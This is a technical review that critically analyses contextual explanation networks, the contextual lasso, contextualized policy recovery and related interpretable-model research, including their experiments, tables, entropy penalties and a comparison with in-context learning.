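Words do better than topics in the workshop paper and the preprint, but topics do better in the journal version. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used 5,000 words and 100 topics in the preprint. The main text of the journal version reports 2,000 words and 200 topics, but its appendix lists 20,000 words and 50 topics. Because both the results and the set-up differ between versions, it is still unclear whether words or topics make better attributes.

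The best earlier model trained on the same labelled reviews, which Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang published in 2016, had an error rate of 7.33 per cent. The topic version's error rate was 1.09 points lower, a difference of about 270 reviews, which is far more than chance would produce with a test set this large. This was a good result for a model trained only on these reviews, but by 2020 BERT-large, a language model trained on huge amounts of other text, had reached an error rate of 4.20 per cent.

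The explanation layer's contribution is harder to judge. The fairest comparison is with the same LSTM without that layer, which the journal's table of error rates omits. In the workshop paper, Al-Shedivat and colleagues report an error of 13.2 per cent for that LSTM and note that similar LSTMs elsewhere had reached 8.1 per cent. Their LSTM could probably have been better, so some of the improvement may have come from better training rather than from predicting through an explanation.

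Al-Shedivat and colleagues also used the generated weights to look for biases. A topic about bad acting and plot gets a strongly negative weight in most reviews and a weight near zero in the others. Topics for particular genres, such as Bollywood films and soap operas, nearly always have negligible weights. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has no particular bias for or against a genre. That doesn't follow, because the encoder reads the whole review, including any mention of Bollywood, and could change the weights on other topics or the constant in response.

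The chart of these weights also doesn't match the dictionary printed in the same paper. The chart's axis for the acting topics runs from −5 to 5, but no weight in the dictionary is larger than 0.7 in either direction, and a mixture of atoms cannot have a larger weight than the largest one in its atoms. The chart and the dictionary presumably describe different models, or the same weights on different scales.

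### Digits and photographs

The image experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The context was the full image, and the attributes were either a greyscale version reduced to 20 by 20 pixels or histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record how strong the edges are in each direction in each part of the image.

| Model | MNIST error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
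|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pixels | 8.00 | 60.1 |
| Logistic regression on edges | 2.98 | 48.6 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.75 | 9.4 |
| Mixture of experts, pixels | 1.23 | 13.0 |
| Mixture of experts, edges | 1.10 | 11.7 |
| Contextual explanation network, pixels | 0.76 | 9.6 |
| Contextual explanation network, edges | 0.73 | 9.2 |

The contextual explanation networks match the plain networks' accuracy. On MNIST, the edge version and the plain network differ by 0.02 points, or two digits out of 10,000. Making every prediction through a linear classifier evidently didn't reduce accuracy on these tasks. The mixtures of experts did clearly worse, so these results favour mixing weights, unlike those from Uganda.

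These experiments provide little evidence about human-understandable explanations. A weight on one grey pixel or on the edges in one corner of a photograph is no easier to interpret than the pixel maps that readable attributes were supposed to replace. The digits are a partial exception, because a set of 400 pixel weights can be drawn as a picture. Al-Shedivat and colleagues found that different atoms showed different ways of writing a zero.

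The attention values also tend to differ between right and wrong answers. The network usually puts nearly all its attention on one atom when it classifies a digit correctly and with confidence, but often spreads it over several when it makes a mistake. Attention also spread out on images that the team had altered to fool the network. A user could treat spread-out attention as a warning that a case is ambiguous or unlike the training data, although the team presents the pattern in charts and doesn't measure how many errors such a warning would catch.

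Another experiment estimated how much the attributes contribute to accuracy by comparing the model's error when it predicts from the context alone with its error when it also uses the attributes. A fall in error from 10 to 5 per cent, for example, is a reduction of 50 per cent. The estimated reduction was between 10 and 20 per cent for the digits and between 40 and 60 per cent for the film reviews. The figure for the digits is low because the attributes are a coarser copy of an image that the encoder has already processed.

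### Hospital patients

The survival experiments used two public data sets. SUPPORT2 covers 9,105 patients, and the same 50 variables served as both context and attributes. The PhysioNet data cover 4,000 patients in intensive care. The context was a 48-hour series of 37 measurements, and the attributes were the last available value of each.

The experiments measured how often each model correctly predicted whether a patient was still alive at the times by which 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the patients had died or left the study. Cox and Aalen are classical statistical models. The plain conditional random field uses one set of weights for all patients. The neural version applies a conditional random field to the unnamed features inside a neural network, so nobody can interpret its weights.

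| Model | SUPPORT2 accuracy at 25 / 50 / 75% | PhysioNet accuracy at 25 / 50 / 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 84.1 / 73.7 / 47.6 | 93.0 / 69.6 / 49.1 |
| Aalen | 87.1 / 66.2 / 45.8 | 93.3 / 78.7 / 57.1 |
| Plain conditional random field | 84.4 / 89.3 / 79.2 | 93.2 / 85.1 / 65.6 |
| Neural conditional random field | 87.7 / 89.6 / 80.1 | 93.9 / 86.3 / 68.1 |
| Contextual explanation network | 84.4 / 96.2 / 83.3 | 94.8 / 87.5 / 70.1 |

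On PhysioNet the contextual explanation network is slightly ahead throughout. On SUPPORT2 it has a large lead at the middle time but is 3.3 points behind the neural model at the earliest one. Al-Shedivat and colleagues write that their networks "outperform or closely match" the neural models on all metrics, which is a generous description of the result at the earliest SUPPORT2 time.

The large lead is also new in the journal version. In the preprint, Al-Shedivat and colleagues reported SUPPORT2 accuracies of 85.5, 90.8 and 81.9 per cent for their network, which put it 1.2 points ahead of the neural model at the middle time, compared with 6.6 in the journal version. The other models' figures are the same in both versions, so the team apparently retrained or retuned only its own network. More tuning might have improved the others as well.

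The weights helped the team find a mistake in the data. The team plotted how the most influential attributes' weights changed over time for individual patients, and noticed a variable called "hospdead", which records whether the patient died in hospital. They removed it because it contained the outcome that the model was supposed to predict. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, since a variable like this makes a model appear more accurate.

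The published chart suggests that other variables may have the same fault. Two of the most influential attributes describe the patient's condition at month 2, and one of these records whether the patient was in a coma or intubated. A doctor who wants to predict survival over the first few weeks cannot know this yet. The team also replaced missing values with −1, so a missing record for month 2 might itself indicate to the model that the patient had already died. Readable weights allow people to spot such variables, but only if they recognise what the variables mean.

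### LIME with noisy or missing attributes

The team also compared its networks with the post hoc method LIME on the digits and the film reviews. In one test, the team added random noise to the attributes x and left the context c clean. At the highest level used for the digits, the noise was about a thousand times as strong as the signal. LIME used the noisy attributes to explain a plain network that predicts from c alone. The contextual explanation network learned and predicted from both the clean context and the noisy attributes. In the other test, the team removed a random selection of the attributes instead.

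LIME's explanations reproduced the plain network's decisions almost perfectly in both tests, even when the attributes were essentially pure noise. The contextual explanation network's accuracy fell as the attributes became noisier or fewer. Al-Shedivat and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations built on poor attributes can be meaningless without any sign of a problem, whereas high accuracy in their network would indicate that the attributes contain a real signal.

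The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two methods had different jobs. LIME gets the plain network's output for the case it explains and has to match it. It can do so with any attributes at all, for example by setting the constant to the right value and every weight to zero. The contextual explanation network has to predict a class that it hasn't been given. A low error therefore means that LIME has copied the plain network successfully, but that the contextual explanation network has predicted well. (When the model to be explained is itself a contextual explanation network, the team proves that LIME recovers the generated weights under certain conditions.)

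A fairer test of LIME would fit each explanation on some altered versions of a case and check it on others. Any large weights LIME had given to noise would probably fail on the fresh samples. If LIME had relied on the constant instead, the explanation would still fit, but its weights would be close to zero, showing that the attributes hardly mattered.

The tests show a practical difference between LIME and contextual explanation networks. Someone who gives LIME useless attributes and checks only how well the explanation fits will get no warning. With a contextual explanation network, the developer will see accuracy fall below that of a plain network. The drawback is that the developer then has a less accurate model, whereas the plain network that LIME explains stays accurate. The warning is also less dependable than the team suggests, because the encoder still had the clean image or text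 and could have put the answer into the constant, although it didn't in these experiments.

The contextual explanation network took at most 0.07 milliseconds to produce an explanation, while LIME took 22 to 77 milliseconds. The team reports a difference of more than three orders of magnitude, which is right for the digits and the satellite images, but for the film reviews the factor is about 540. The extra layer made training 18.6 per cent slower for the digits and less than 2 per cent slower for the other two tasks.

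### Small training sets

If simple explanations keep a network from overfitting, they should help most when there are few training examples. The team tested this by training on 1 to 30 per cent of the digits and 2 to 50 per cent of the reviews. The contextual explanation network with topics as attributes needed about a tenth as many reviews as the plain LSTM to reach the same accuracy. The gain was noticeable but moderate with words as attributes, and there was no gain on the digits.

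These findings are narrower than the earlier claims. In the preprint, Al-Shedivat and colleagues wrote that their networks in general need far fewer examples to come close to their best accuracy. In the journal version, they limit the large gain to film reviews with topics, although they omit that limit in the abstract, where they still mention better performance "in data-scarce settings".

Even the gain with topics may have another cause. The topic model reduces each review to a short list of numbers without using labels, and a classifier can learn from that list with far fewer labelled examples than a network that starts from raw text. The plain LSTM didn't have the topics, and if it was as poorly trained as the one in the workshop paper, its accuracy was also easy to match. Training an LSTM on the same small samples with the topics as an extra input would separate the benefit of the topics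 from that of the explanation layer.

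## Later context encoders: sparse weights, patient histories and in-context learning

The dictionary in a contextual explanation network does not guarantee a short explanation, because a mixture of sparse atoms can still use many attributes. Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023) make the same criticism in *The Contextual Lasso*. Their encoder sets many weights to exactly zero, and the context determines which ones.

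### Weights that are exactly zero

The ordinary lasso fits one list of weights for all cases and limits the sum of their absolute values to a budget λ. The contextual lasso gives each case its own weights and applies the budget to their average over the n training cases:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖θ(cᵢ)‖₁ ≤ λ

A smaller λ produces more zeros, whereas in dictionary learning a larger penalty coefficient does. One case may exceed the budget if others stay below it.

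The last layer of the network, the projection layer, enforces the limit. The earlier layers produce unrestricted weights η(cᵢ), almost none of them zero. The projection layer replaces them with the closest weights, measured by squared distance, that meet the budget. The result has a simple form:

θⱼ(cᵢ) = sign(ηⱼ(cᵢ)) · max(|ηⱼ(cᵢ)| − τ, 0)

Every weight moves towards zero by the same amount τ, and a weight smaller than τ in absolute value becomes exactly zero. To find τ, the layer sorts the absolute values of all weights across all cases and calculates how much to subtract so that what is left adds up to the budget.

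In an invented example with two flats and λ = 2.5, the weights may add up to 5 in absolute value across both flats, which requires τ = 1:

| Flat | Renovation | Floor | Lift | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre, before projection | 3 | −2.5 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Suburb, before projection | 2 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| City centre, after projection | 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Suburb, after projection | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

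The weight becomes zero for the lift in the centre and for the floor in the suburb. After training, τ stays fixed, so the weights for a new flat depend only on its own context.

The surviving weights also shrink, so they understate the effects the encoder found. Thompson and colleagues correct for this with a second network that keeps the same zeros but does not shrink the other weights. They blend the two networks' weights in the proportion that works best on held-out data. In simulations, the blend hardly changed the accuracy but selected the right attributes more often, mainly in large samples.

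### House prices, energy use and Parkinson's disease

Thompson and colleagues illustrate the method with property sales in Beijing. The context is a flat's longitude and latitude, and the model predicts its price per square metre from five attributes: whether there is a lift, the state of renovation, the floor, and the numbers of living rooms and bathrooms.

In the inner city, where older buildings typically have no lift, the weight for lifts is zero and a higher floor lowers the price. Farther out, the weight for the floor is mostly zero. Renovation raises the price everywhere, most of all in the centre. But the team had ruled out negative weights for lifts and renovation in advance, so the results could not have shown a district where renovation lowers the price.

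The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data. Relative loss is the squared error divided by that of a model that predicts the same price for every flat. Lassonet is a neural network that selects one set of inputs for all cases. LLSPIN selects inputs case by case but does not separate context from attributes.

| Model | Relative loss | Attributes used, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.892 | 5.0 |
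| LLSPIN | 0.729 | 4.5 |
| Lassonet | 0.521 | 5.0 |
| Deep neural network | 0.515 | 5.0 |
| Context encoder without projection | 0.505 | 5.0 |
| Contextual lasso | 0.498 | 2.9 |

The encoder without projection is a contextual explanation network with unconstrained weights, and it is almost as accurate as the contextual lasso. The large improvement over the lasso therefore comes from letting the model vary with location, while the projection layer removes two of the five attributes without reducing accuracy. As in the Ugandan model, some of that improvement may come from the constant alone, which varies with location and can capture which districts are expensive. A model with a varying constant and fixed attribute weights would show how much the varying weights add, but the comparison doesn't include one. It also omits the dictionary encoder, the version that Thompson and colleagues criticise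 for its lack of sparsity.

Sparsity made a bigger difference in predicting the energy use of a house in Mons, Belgium. The 25 attributes were temperature and humidity readings from the rooms and local weather data, and the context was the month, day of the week and hour. The contextual lasso used 2.8 attributes on average and had a relative loss of 0.356. Without projection, the encoder used all 25 and had a loss of 0.387. The lasso used 11.6 and had a loss of 0.690.

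The number of non-zero weights, 2.8 on average, varies with the time of day. Between ten in the evening and six in the morning, the median case has none, so the model predicts from the time alone. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the indoor sensors are irrelevant at night because little happens in the house. The explanations are longer around lunch and dinner.

The third data set contains 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease. The model uses 16 characteristics of the voice to predict how far the disease has progressed, with age and sex as the context. It fits a curve for each characteristic instead of a single weight. The contextual lasso had a relative loss of 0.113 and used only 1.6 characteristics on average. The next best model, lassonet, had a relative loss of 0.263.

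This result is weak evidence of accuracy for a new patient, because the team split the recordings at random and the same patients almost certainly appear in both the training and the test data. Among 42 people, age and sex come close to identifying an individual, and the encoder could use them to memorise how ill each patient was. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that adapt to context, warns that even a large data set is not enough if it covers too few distinct contexts. The small number of patients also limits what can be concluded from the fitted curves. One measure of noise in the voice has no effect for women of 70 and a clear effect at 75, a difference that may depend on a handful of people.

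Simulated data allow a cleaner test, because the correct zeros are known. The contextual lasso recovered them almost perfectly with large samples, but was about as accurate as most of its competitors with small ones. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem yet guarantees this recovery. They have released the method as a Julia package.

### Patient histories

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics looks at today's measurements in the light of what has already happened. Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, built a context encoder on this idea. The context is the patient's history up to the previous step, including the doctor's earlier decisions. The attributes are the current measurements, and the class is the doctor's next decision:

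θₜ = g(x₁, a₁, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the list of measurements at step t, with a 1 added for the constant term, and aₜ is 1 if the doctor prescribes. The model predicts aₜ by logistic regression on xₜ with weights θₜ. The encoder g is a recurrent network, so it can update the weights after every step. At the first step there is no history, so all patients get the same weights. The model has an L1 penalty to discourage large weights but no projection layer to make weights exactly zero.

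The model imitates doctors. A high probability of antibiotics means that doctors usually prescribed them in such cases, whether or not the drugs helped.

Deuschel and colleagues tested the model on two sets of records. The first follows 4,195 intensive-care patients for up to six days, with seven measurements taken daily, such as temperature, white blood cell count and creatinine (a waste product whose level rises when the kidneys fail). The team predicted each day's prescription from the previous day's values, to avoid using measurements taken after a treatment had begun. The second set covers 1,605 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease. For each visit, the model predicted whether the doctor would order a brain scan, based on a dementia score and the result of the last scan.

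| Model | AUC, antibiotics | AUC, brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.65 | 0.60 or 0.44 |
| POETREE | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Contextualized policy recovery | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Plain recurrent networks | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.72 |

INTERPOLE and POETREE are earlier interpretable models of decisions. INTERPOLE represents what the doctor believes about the patient, and POETREE uses decision trees that carry information from one step to the next. Deuschel and colleagues took both models' scores from earlier publications, two of which report different scores for INTERPOLE on the brain scans. The published antibiotics scores use eight measurements, whereas Deuschel and colleagues dropped one of them, haemoglobin, because it nearly duplicated another. With all eight, their own model's best AUC is 0.80, still well above 0.68.

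The plain recurrent networks are the more informative comparison, because the team trained them on the same data. Compared with them, predicting through a linear model lowered AUC by one or two points on antibiotics and did not lower it on brain scans.

Much of the accuracy on antibiotics probably comes from information about whether the patient received them the day before. When the team grouped the generated weights by similarity, 99.8 per cent of the patients in one group had received antibiotics the previous day, and 99.3 per cent of those in another had not. The constant was positive for patients on antibiotics and negative for the others, so the model mainly predicts that doctors will continue what they were doing. The logistic regression apparently lacked the previous day's prescription, or its AUC would hardly have been as low as 0.57. Adding it would make a much stronger baseline.

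On the brain scans, Deuschel and colleagues tried a baseline of this kind, fitting a separate logistic regression for each distinct history. Its AUC was 0.71, one point below the encoder's. An encoder is more useful when the context includes a continuous variable, because fitting separate regressions is then impractical. When they added age and sex to the context, the encoder's AUC rose to 0.763.

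For patients already on antibiotics, the weight on creatinine means that a high level lowers the predicted chance that treatment continues. Antibiotics can damage the kidneys, so Deuschel and colleagues conclude that doctors first look for infection and later watch for side effects. The weights are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm what the doctors were thinking. The team's most striking example, in which high creatinine moves patients to a group that gets no antibiotics, is based on seven observations in the training data.

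A second version of the model includes past measurements in the explanation itself. It adds a weighted term for each earlier step to the score:

θₜ·xₜ + α βₜ₋₁·[xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁] + α(1 − α) βₜ₋₂·[xₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₂] + …

The fixed number α, between 0 and 1, makes older steps count less. The AUC for antibiotics is slightly lower, at 0.79 to 0.80. Deuschel and colleagues call this version globally interpretable, but neural networks still generate every θ and β from the patient's earlier history. A reader can see how much each past measurement counted for one patient, but cannot apply the same weights to another patient.

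### One formula for several encoders

Deuschel and colleagues also give a formula that covers their model and its predecessors:

θ = h(c) = ZᵀQ, where Z = g(c)

The encoder g turns the context into a list Z of K numbers. Q is a matrix with K rows and one column for each weight in θ. Multiplying Z by Q gives Z₁ times the first row of Q, plus Z₂ times the second, and so on.

| Model | Encoder g | Matrix Q |
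|---|---|---|
| Varying-coefficient model | linear function | identity |
| Contextual explanation network with a dictionary | deep network, with ‖Z‖ = 1 | the atoms |
| Contextualized policy recovery | recurrent network | identity |

When Q holds the atoms of a dictionary, Z holds the attention values. The identity matrix leaves Z unchanged, so the encoder outputs the weights directly.

The linear g in the table is only a special case of varying-coefficient models, which traditionally allow any smooth function of the context. The table's condition ‖Z‖ = 1 fits attention values only if it means that they are non-negative and add up to 1. The Euclidean length of an even split between two atoms is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, rather than 1.

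The formula also shows that contextualized policy recovery is a contextual explanation network with unconstrained weights and a recurrent encoder. Al-Shedivat and colleagues had already used recurrent encoders to predict survival. The new element is that the context includes past decisions.

### Gene networks for individual tumours

A context encoder can also generate the parameters of models other than classifiers. In *Learning to estimate sample-specific transcriptional networks for 7,000 tumors* (2025), the encoder outputs a gene regulatory network for each tumour, a model of how the activity of some genes depends on that of others. Biologists usually estimate such a network from many samples at once, which hides the differences between patients. Yao and colleagues describe contextualized networks as mixtures of a few archetypal networks, which act as the dictionary's atoms, in proportions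 that depend on the context.

The test was whether the networks help predict survival. For each tissue type, a separate regression predicted survival from one of three descriptions of the patient: the raw gene activity, the tumour's established molecular subtype, or the generated network. The measure was the concordance index, which is the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the correct order of survival, with guessing giving 0.5.

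| Description of the patient | Average over patients | Average over tissues |
|---|---|---|
| Gene activity | 0.620 | 0.565 |
| Molecular subtype | 0.598 | 0.569 |
| Generated network | 0.647 | 0.592 |

The networks do best on both averages, and they beat gene activity by 2.7 points when every patient counts equally. They evidently contain some information about survival that the regression could not extract from gene activity alone. They may still not describe each tumour's biology correctly, since a useful summary of the data could improve the prediction even if many of its links were wrong. The general software package for contextualized models is contextualized.ml.

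### Averaging over similar cases

A classifier for a single case may seem impossible to estimate, since one case provides only one outcome. Varying-coefficient models solve this problem by borrowing from similar cases. To value a flat in a particular street, a statistician can fit a regression to all the sales in the city and give more weight to those nearby. In symbols, the estimate for a new context c* is

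θ̂(c*) = the θ that maximises Σᵢ K(cᵢ, c*) log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

The kernel K measures how similar two contexts are. LIME fits its explanations in much the same way, but it uses altered copies of one case and a classifier's outputs, whereas this method uses real cases and their true outcomes.

If the model uses squared error and fits only a constant, with no attributes, its estimate is a weighted average. Suppose three flats sold for 10, 7 and 3, and their similarities to the new location are 1, 0.5 and 0. The estimate is then (10 + 3.5) / 1.5 = 9.

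A context encoder doesn't look up old cases when it predicts, yet Yao and colleagues prove that one simple kind gives the same predictions as a method that does. The encoder must have the form θ(c) = Bφ(c), where φ turns the context into a fixed list of features and training adjusts only the matrix B. Training must minimise the squared error plus a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squares of the numbers in B. The prediction is then

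x·Bφ(c)

which is a weighted sum of products, each of one attribute and one context feature. The model is therefore an ordinary ridge regression on those products, and a standard identity turns its prediction into

ŷ = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹ y

This is kernel ridge regression. The vector y holds the outcomes of the training cases, K their similarities to one another, and k their similarities to the new case. The similarity of two cases is (x·x′)(φ(c)·φ(c′)), the similarity of their attributes times the similarity of their contexts. If φ is (1, 0) for towns and (0, 1) for villages, the similarity between any town and any village is zero. Predictions for towns then depend only on other towns, so the result is the same as fitting separate regressions for towns and villages.

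The prediction is a weighted sum of past outcomes, Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ, but not strictly an average, because the weights αᵢ can be negative and need not add up to 1. For example, with λ = 1 and a single training case that has similarity 1 to itself and to the new case, kernel ridge regression predicts half of that case's outcome, while the locally weighted average above predicts all of it. Yao and colleagues write that the local method "reduces to" kernel ridge regression under squared loss, but this is an overstatement, because the two methods are related but can give different predictions.

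The conditions also exclude the main encoders in use. The contextual lasso has a threshold, and its budget limits absolute values instead of squares. Contextualized policy recovery and the Ugandan poverty network both use a logistic loss and train the layers that produce φ. For these models, averaging over similar cases is a helpful but unproven description.

### The comparison with in-context learning

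A language model can often perform a new task when its prompt includes a few worked examples, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. Most such models are transformers, which combine information from different parts of the prompt by attention, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. These weights resemble kernel weights, where the new question corresponds to c* and the examples correspond to the past cases.

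Yao and colleagues claim an exact match for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, in two cases. In the first, the attention is fixed and ridge regression fits only the final output weights. In the second, training changes all the parameters, but so little that the network's output is nearly a linear function of them. Both cases lead to kernel regression under squared loss. The team calls the result "expository" because it combines known facts, and notes that it doesn't cover other losses or nonlinear output layers.

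A more basic gap is that the attention layer in the proof receives the attributes and contexts of the examples but not their outcomes. The outcomes are used only when ridge regression fits the output weights, which is ordinary training. In in-context learning, the outcomes are instead in the prompt and the parameters stay fixed. The first result would hold for any fixed set of features, whether or not they came from attention, so it doesn't establish what a language model does with the examples in its prompt.

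Experiments provide more direct evidence. Akyürek and colleagues (2022), cited by Yao and colleagues, found that transformers trained on linear regression problems can learn to apply ridge regression to the examples in a prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) found that such transformers can in effect perform gradient descent as they process the prompt. These transformers do receive the outcomes in the prompt, but they were trained on artificial regression problems, whereas large language models are trained on text.

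The same review reports that the choice of example inputs often matters more to in-context learning than whether their labels are correct, which counts against extending the account to language models. In kernel regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the sign of the prediction. A language model that gives much the same answer with wrong labels must be doing something else, perhaps using the examples only to identify the task.

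Even an exact match would not make in-context learning readable in the way a context encoder is. An official could use the kernel weights to see which other villages influenced a prediction of "poor", but not how much the water supply counted, because the language model never outputs a θ.

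## Where case-specific weights mislead

An official who has a village's generated weights and survey answers can reproduce the last step of the prediction by hand, but may still misinterpret the weights. The encoder may have recognised the class from the images, so that the survey answers contribute nothing to the prediction, or it may have generated one of many sets of weights that would all give the same prediction. Even sound weights can be a poor guide to what would happen if the village changed, and they don't explain why the encoder generated them for this village.

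### When the context gives the class away

A contextual explanation network can predict accurately by generating weights that make good use of the attributes. It can also do so by recognising the class from the context and generating weights that produce this class whatever the attributes are. Al-Shedivat and colleagues call such weights spurious explanations. They expect them to arise if the context predicts the class well and already contains the information in the attributes, or if the attributes predict the class badly even within one context.

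An artificial dataset illustrates the problem. It has three dimensions, one for the context and two for the attributes. No single plane separates the two classes, but the context alone identifies the class perfectly. The dictionary has two atoms. After ordinary training, the encoder uses one atom for every point in one class and the other atom for every point in the other, so neither atom separates the two classes.

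A smaller invented example shows why training doesn't prevent this. It has four contexts and one attribute x, and the table gives the scores of two models that a network could learn.

| Context | x | Class | Score, spurious model | Score, useful model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 3x − 8 = −11 | 5x = −5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3x + 8 = 11 | 5x = 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3x − 8 = −5 | −5x = −5 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 3x + 8 = 5 | −5x = 5 |

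Both models classify every case correctly, each time with a probability above 99 per cent. In the useful model, changing x reverses the prediction. In the spurious model, the constant alone determines the prediction, even though the attribute has a sizeable weight of 3. Training does not favour the useful model, and the likelihood is slightly higher for the spurious one because two of its scores are more extreme.

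The remedy that Al-Shedivat and colleagues propose uses the conditional entropy H(Y | θ), which measures how uncertain the class remains for someone who knows the weights but not the attributes:

H(Y | θ) = −Σ P(y, θ) log₂ P(y | θ)

The sum runs over all classes and all sets of weights. In the spurious model the entropy is 0 bits, because the weights alone determine the class. The useful model applies each of its two rules to one case of each class, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. Training can favour the useful model by minimising L − γH(Y | θ), where L is the usual loss and γ sets the strength of the penalty. On the artificial data, this penalty led the encoder to select planes that separate the classes.

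The preprint omits the minus sign from its entropy formula. Maximising the formula as printed would push the true entropy down to zero, which is the failure the penalty is meant to prevent.

### Estimating the entropy

Computing H(Y | θ) exactly would require all the cases that share the same weights. The preprint instead estimates it from a batch B of training examples:

H ≈ −(1/|B|) Σᵢ Σ_y P(y | xᵢ, φ(cᵢ)) log₂ p̄ᵢ(y), where p̄ᵢ(y) = (1/|B|) Σⱼ P(y | xⱼ, φ(cᵢ))

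For each case i, the estimate applies the case's weights φ(cᵢ) to the attributes of every case in the batch and averages the predictions. If the weights produce the same class for every case's attributes, the average is close to 0 or 1 and the entropy is close to zero. In the invented example, this estimate correctly gives almost 0 bits for the spurious model and 1 bit for the useful one.

Its weakness is that it pairs weights and attributes that never occur together, such as the weights for a city centre and the answers from a remote village. In the journal version, Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore average only over attributes that occur in the same context, P(x | c). They suggest approximating this distribution by slightly changing xᵢ or by training a model of it.

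If applied exactly, this correction defeats the purpose of the penalty. The average of the model's predictions over P(x | c) is P(y | c), so the formula measures how uncertain the class is given the context. In the invented example, context 1 always comes with x = −1 and class 0, so the result is close to 0 bits for both models. No accurate model can score higher than that when the context identifies the class. Small changes to xᵢ may still help, but only if they are large enough to alter the prediction.

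The entropy is also misleading with an unconstrained encoder, which can give every context slightly different weights, for example 5.01 in one and 5.02 in another. Someone who knew the exact weights could then identify the context and, from it, the class. H(Y | θ) would be zero even though the attributes determined the predictions. The penalty makes most sense when the encoder selects one atom at a time from a small dictionary.

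A cruder check on a trained model is to shuffle the attributes, so that each case keeps its generated weights but gets another case's attributes. In the example, the spurious model would still classify everything correctly, while the useful model's accuracy would drop to about 50 per cent. Shuffling produces the same odd combinations as the preprint's estimate, so a large drop proves that the predictions depend on the attributes, but not that they do so sensibly.

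### How much the attributes add in Uganda

For the poverty model, Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimate a conditional entropy of about 77 per cent (presumably of one bit) for places that get the weight vector M1 and 72 per cent for those that get M2. They write that these values, together with the model's high accuracy, make them confident in the explanations.

An entropy of 0.77 bits corresponds to a split of about 77.5 to 22.5 between the classes, and 0.72 bits to a split of 80 to 20. If the estimates are right, someone who knew only which vector the encoder had selected, and always guessed the more common class, would be right in 77.5 to 80 per cent of cases. The whole network reached 81.5 per cent, so the survey answers would have added between 1.5 and 4 percentage points.

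That is hard to reconcile with the other results. The encoder selects the vector from the images alone, and a logistic regression on the same image features was right only 62.5 per cent of the time. Perhaps the encoder extracted much more from the images than the regression could, or perhaps the entropy estimates are too low. The two percentages are a weak basis for confidence, but counting the poor clusters under each vector would settle the question.

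Al-Shedivat and colleagues also offer a guarantee, their fourth proposition. Suppose that the network's expected accuracy is at least 1 − ε and that H(Y | θ) is at least δ. Then the gain in accuracy from using the attributes as well as the weights, compared with the weights alone, is at least

(δ − 1) / log₂|Y| − ε

where |Y| is the number of classes. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to error. If e is the error rate of the best guess from the weights alone, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, then

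h(e) + e log₂(|Y| − 1) ≥ H(Y | θ)

The proof replaces h(e) with 1, its largest possible value, and log₂(|Y| − 1) with the slightly larger log₂|Y|. Solving for e gives e ≥ (δ − 1) / log₂|Y|, and subtracting the network's own error ε gives the proposition.

With two classes, the proposition cannot guarantee that the attributes improve accuracy. The entropy cannot exceed 1 bit, so δ − 1 is at most zero and the bound is never positive. For Uganda, δ = 0.72 and ε = 0.185 give a bound of about −0.47, which means only that the attributes lowered accuracy by no more than 47 points. The film reviews also have two classes, so the proposition cannot guarantee an improvement there either.

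The bound becomes informative with more classes. With ten digits, δ can be as high as log₂10, or 3.32 bits, and the bound then reaches 0.70 − ε. This is still cautious, because if the weights left all ten digits equally likely, the best guess would be right one time in ten, and the attributes would contribute at least 0.90 − ε.

The two-class case only needs a proof with a tighter bound. When |Y| is 2, log₂(|Y| − 1) is zero and Fano's inequality becomes h(e) ≥ δ. If the entropy is 1 bit, predicting from the weights alone gives an error rate of 50 per cent, and the attributes contribute at least 0.5 − ε. The Ugandan estimates give the 1.5 to 4 points calculated above.

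### The price of the penalty

H(Y | θ) can never exceed H(Y), the overall uncertainty about the class. For a disease that affects one person in a hundred, H(Y) is only 0.08 bits, so a low H(Y | θ) would not show that the explanations are spurious. The fair comparison is between H(Y | θ) and H(Y).

The entropy penalty can also suppress a real pattern. In the antibiotics model of Deuschel and colleagues, the constant captures doctors' tendency to continue yesterday's treatment. A strong penalty would discourage the encoder from using that tendency. The modeller could instead move yesterday's prescription from the context to the attributes, where it would be visible in the explanation.

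If the attributes are uninformative, the penalty forces a trade-off between accuracy and entropy. Al-Shedivat and colleagues regard low accuracy with high entropy as a sign that the attributes cannot predict the class within the chosen type of explanation. The developer then knows to look for better attributes.

Other models that learn to explain have a similar problem. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector picks the parts of an input that matter, and a predictor tests the selection by predicting the class from those parts. The two networks can learn a code in which the choice of parts signals the class. For instance, the selector could reveal one blank pixel in the top left corner for every image of a 3 and one in the bottom right corner for every image of an 8. The predictor would learn this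 code and classify the digits correctly, although the pixels have nothing to do with the digits' shapes.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X, which evaluates the selections with a predictor that approximates the true probability of each class given any subset of the input. This predictor has not learned the selector's code, so a blank corner does not help it predict the class. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains the selector against a predictor of this kind from the start. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) recommends separate training for the same reason, but warns that the explanations may still be unfaithful for inputs unlike the training data.

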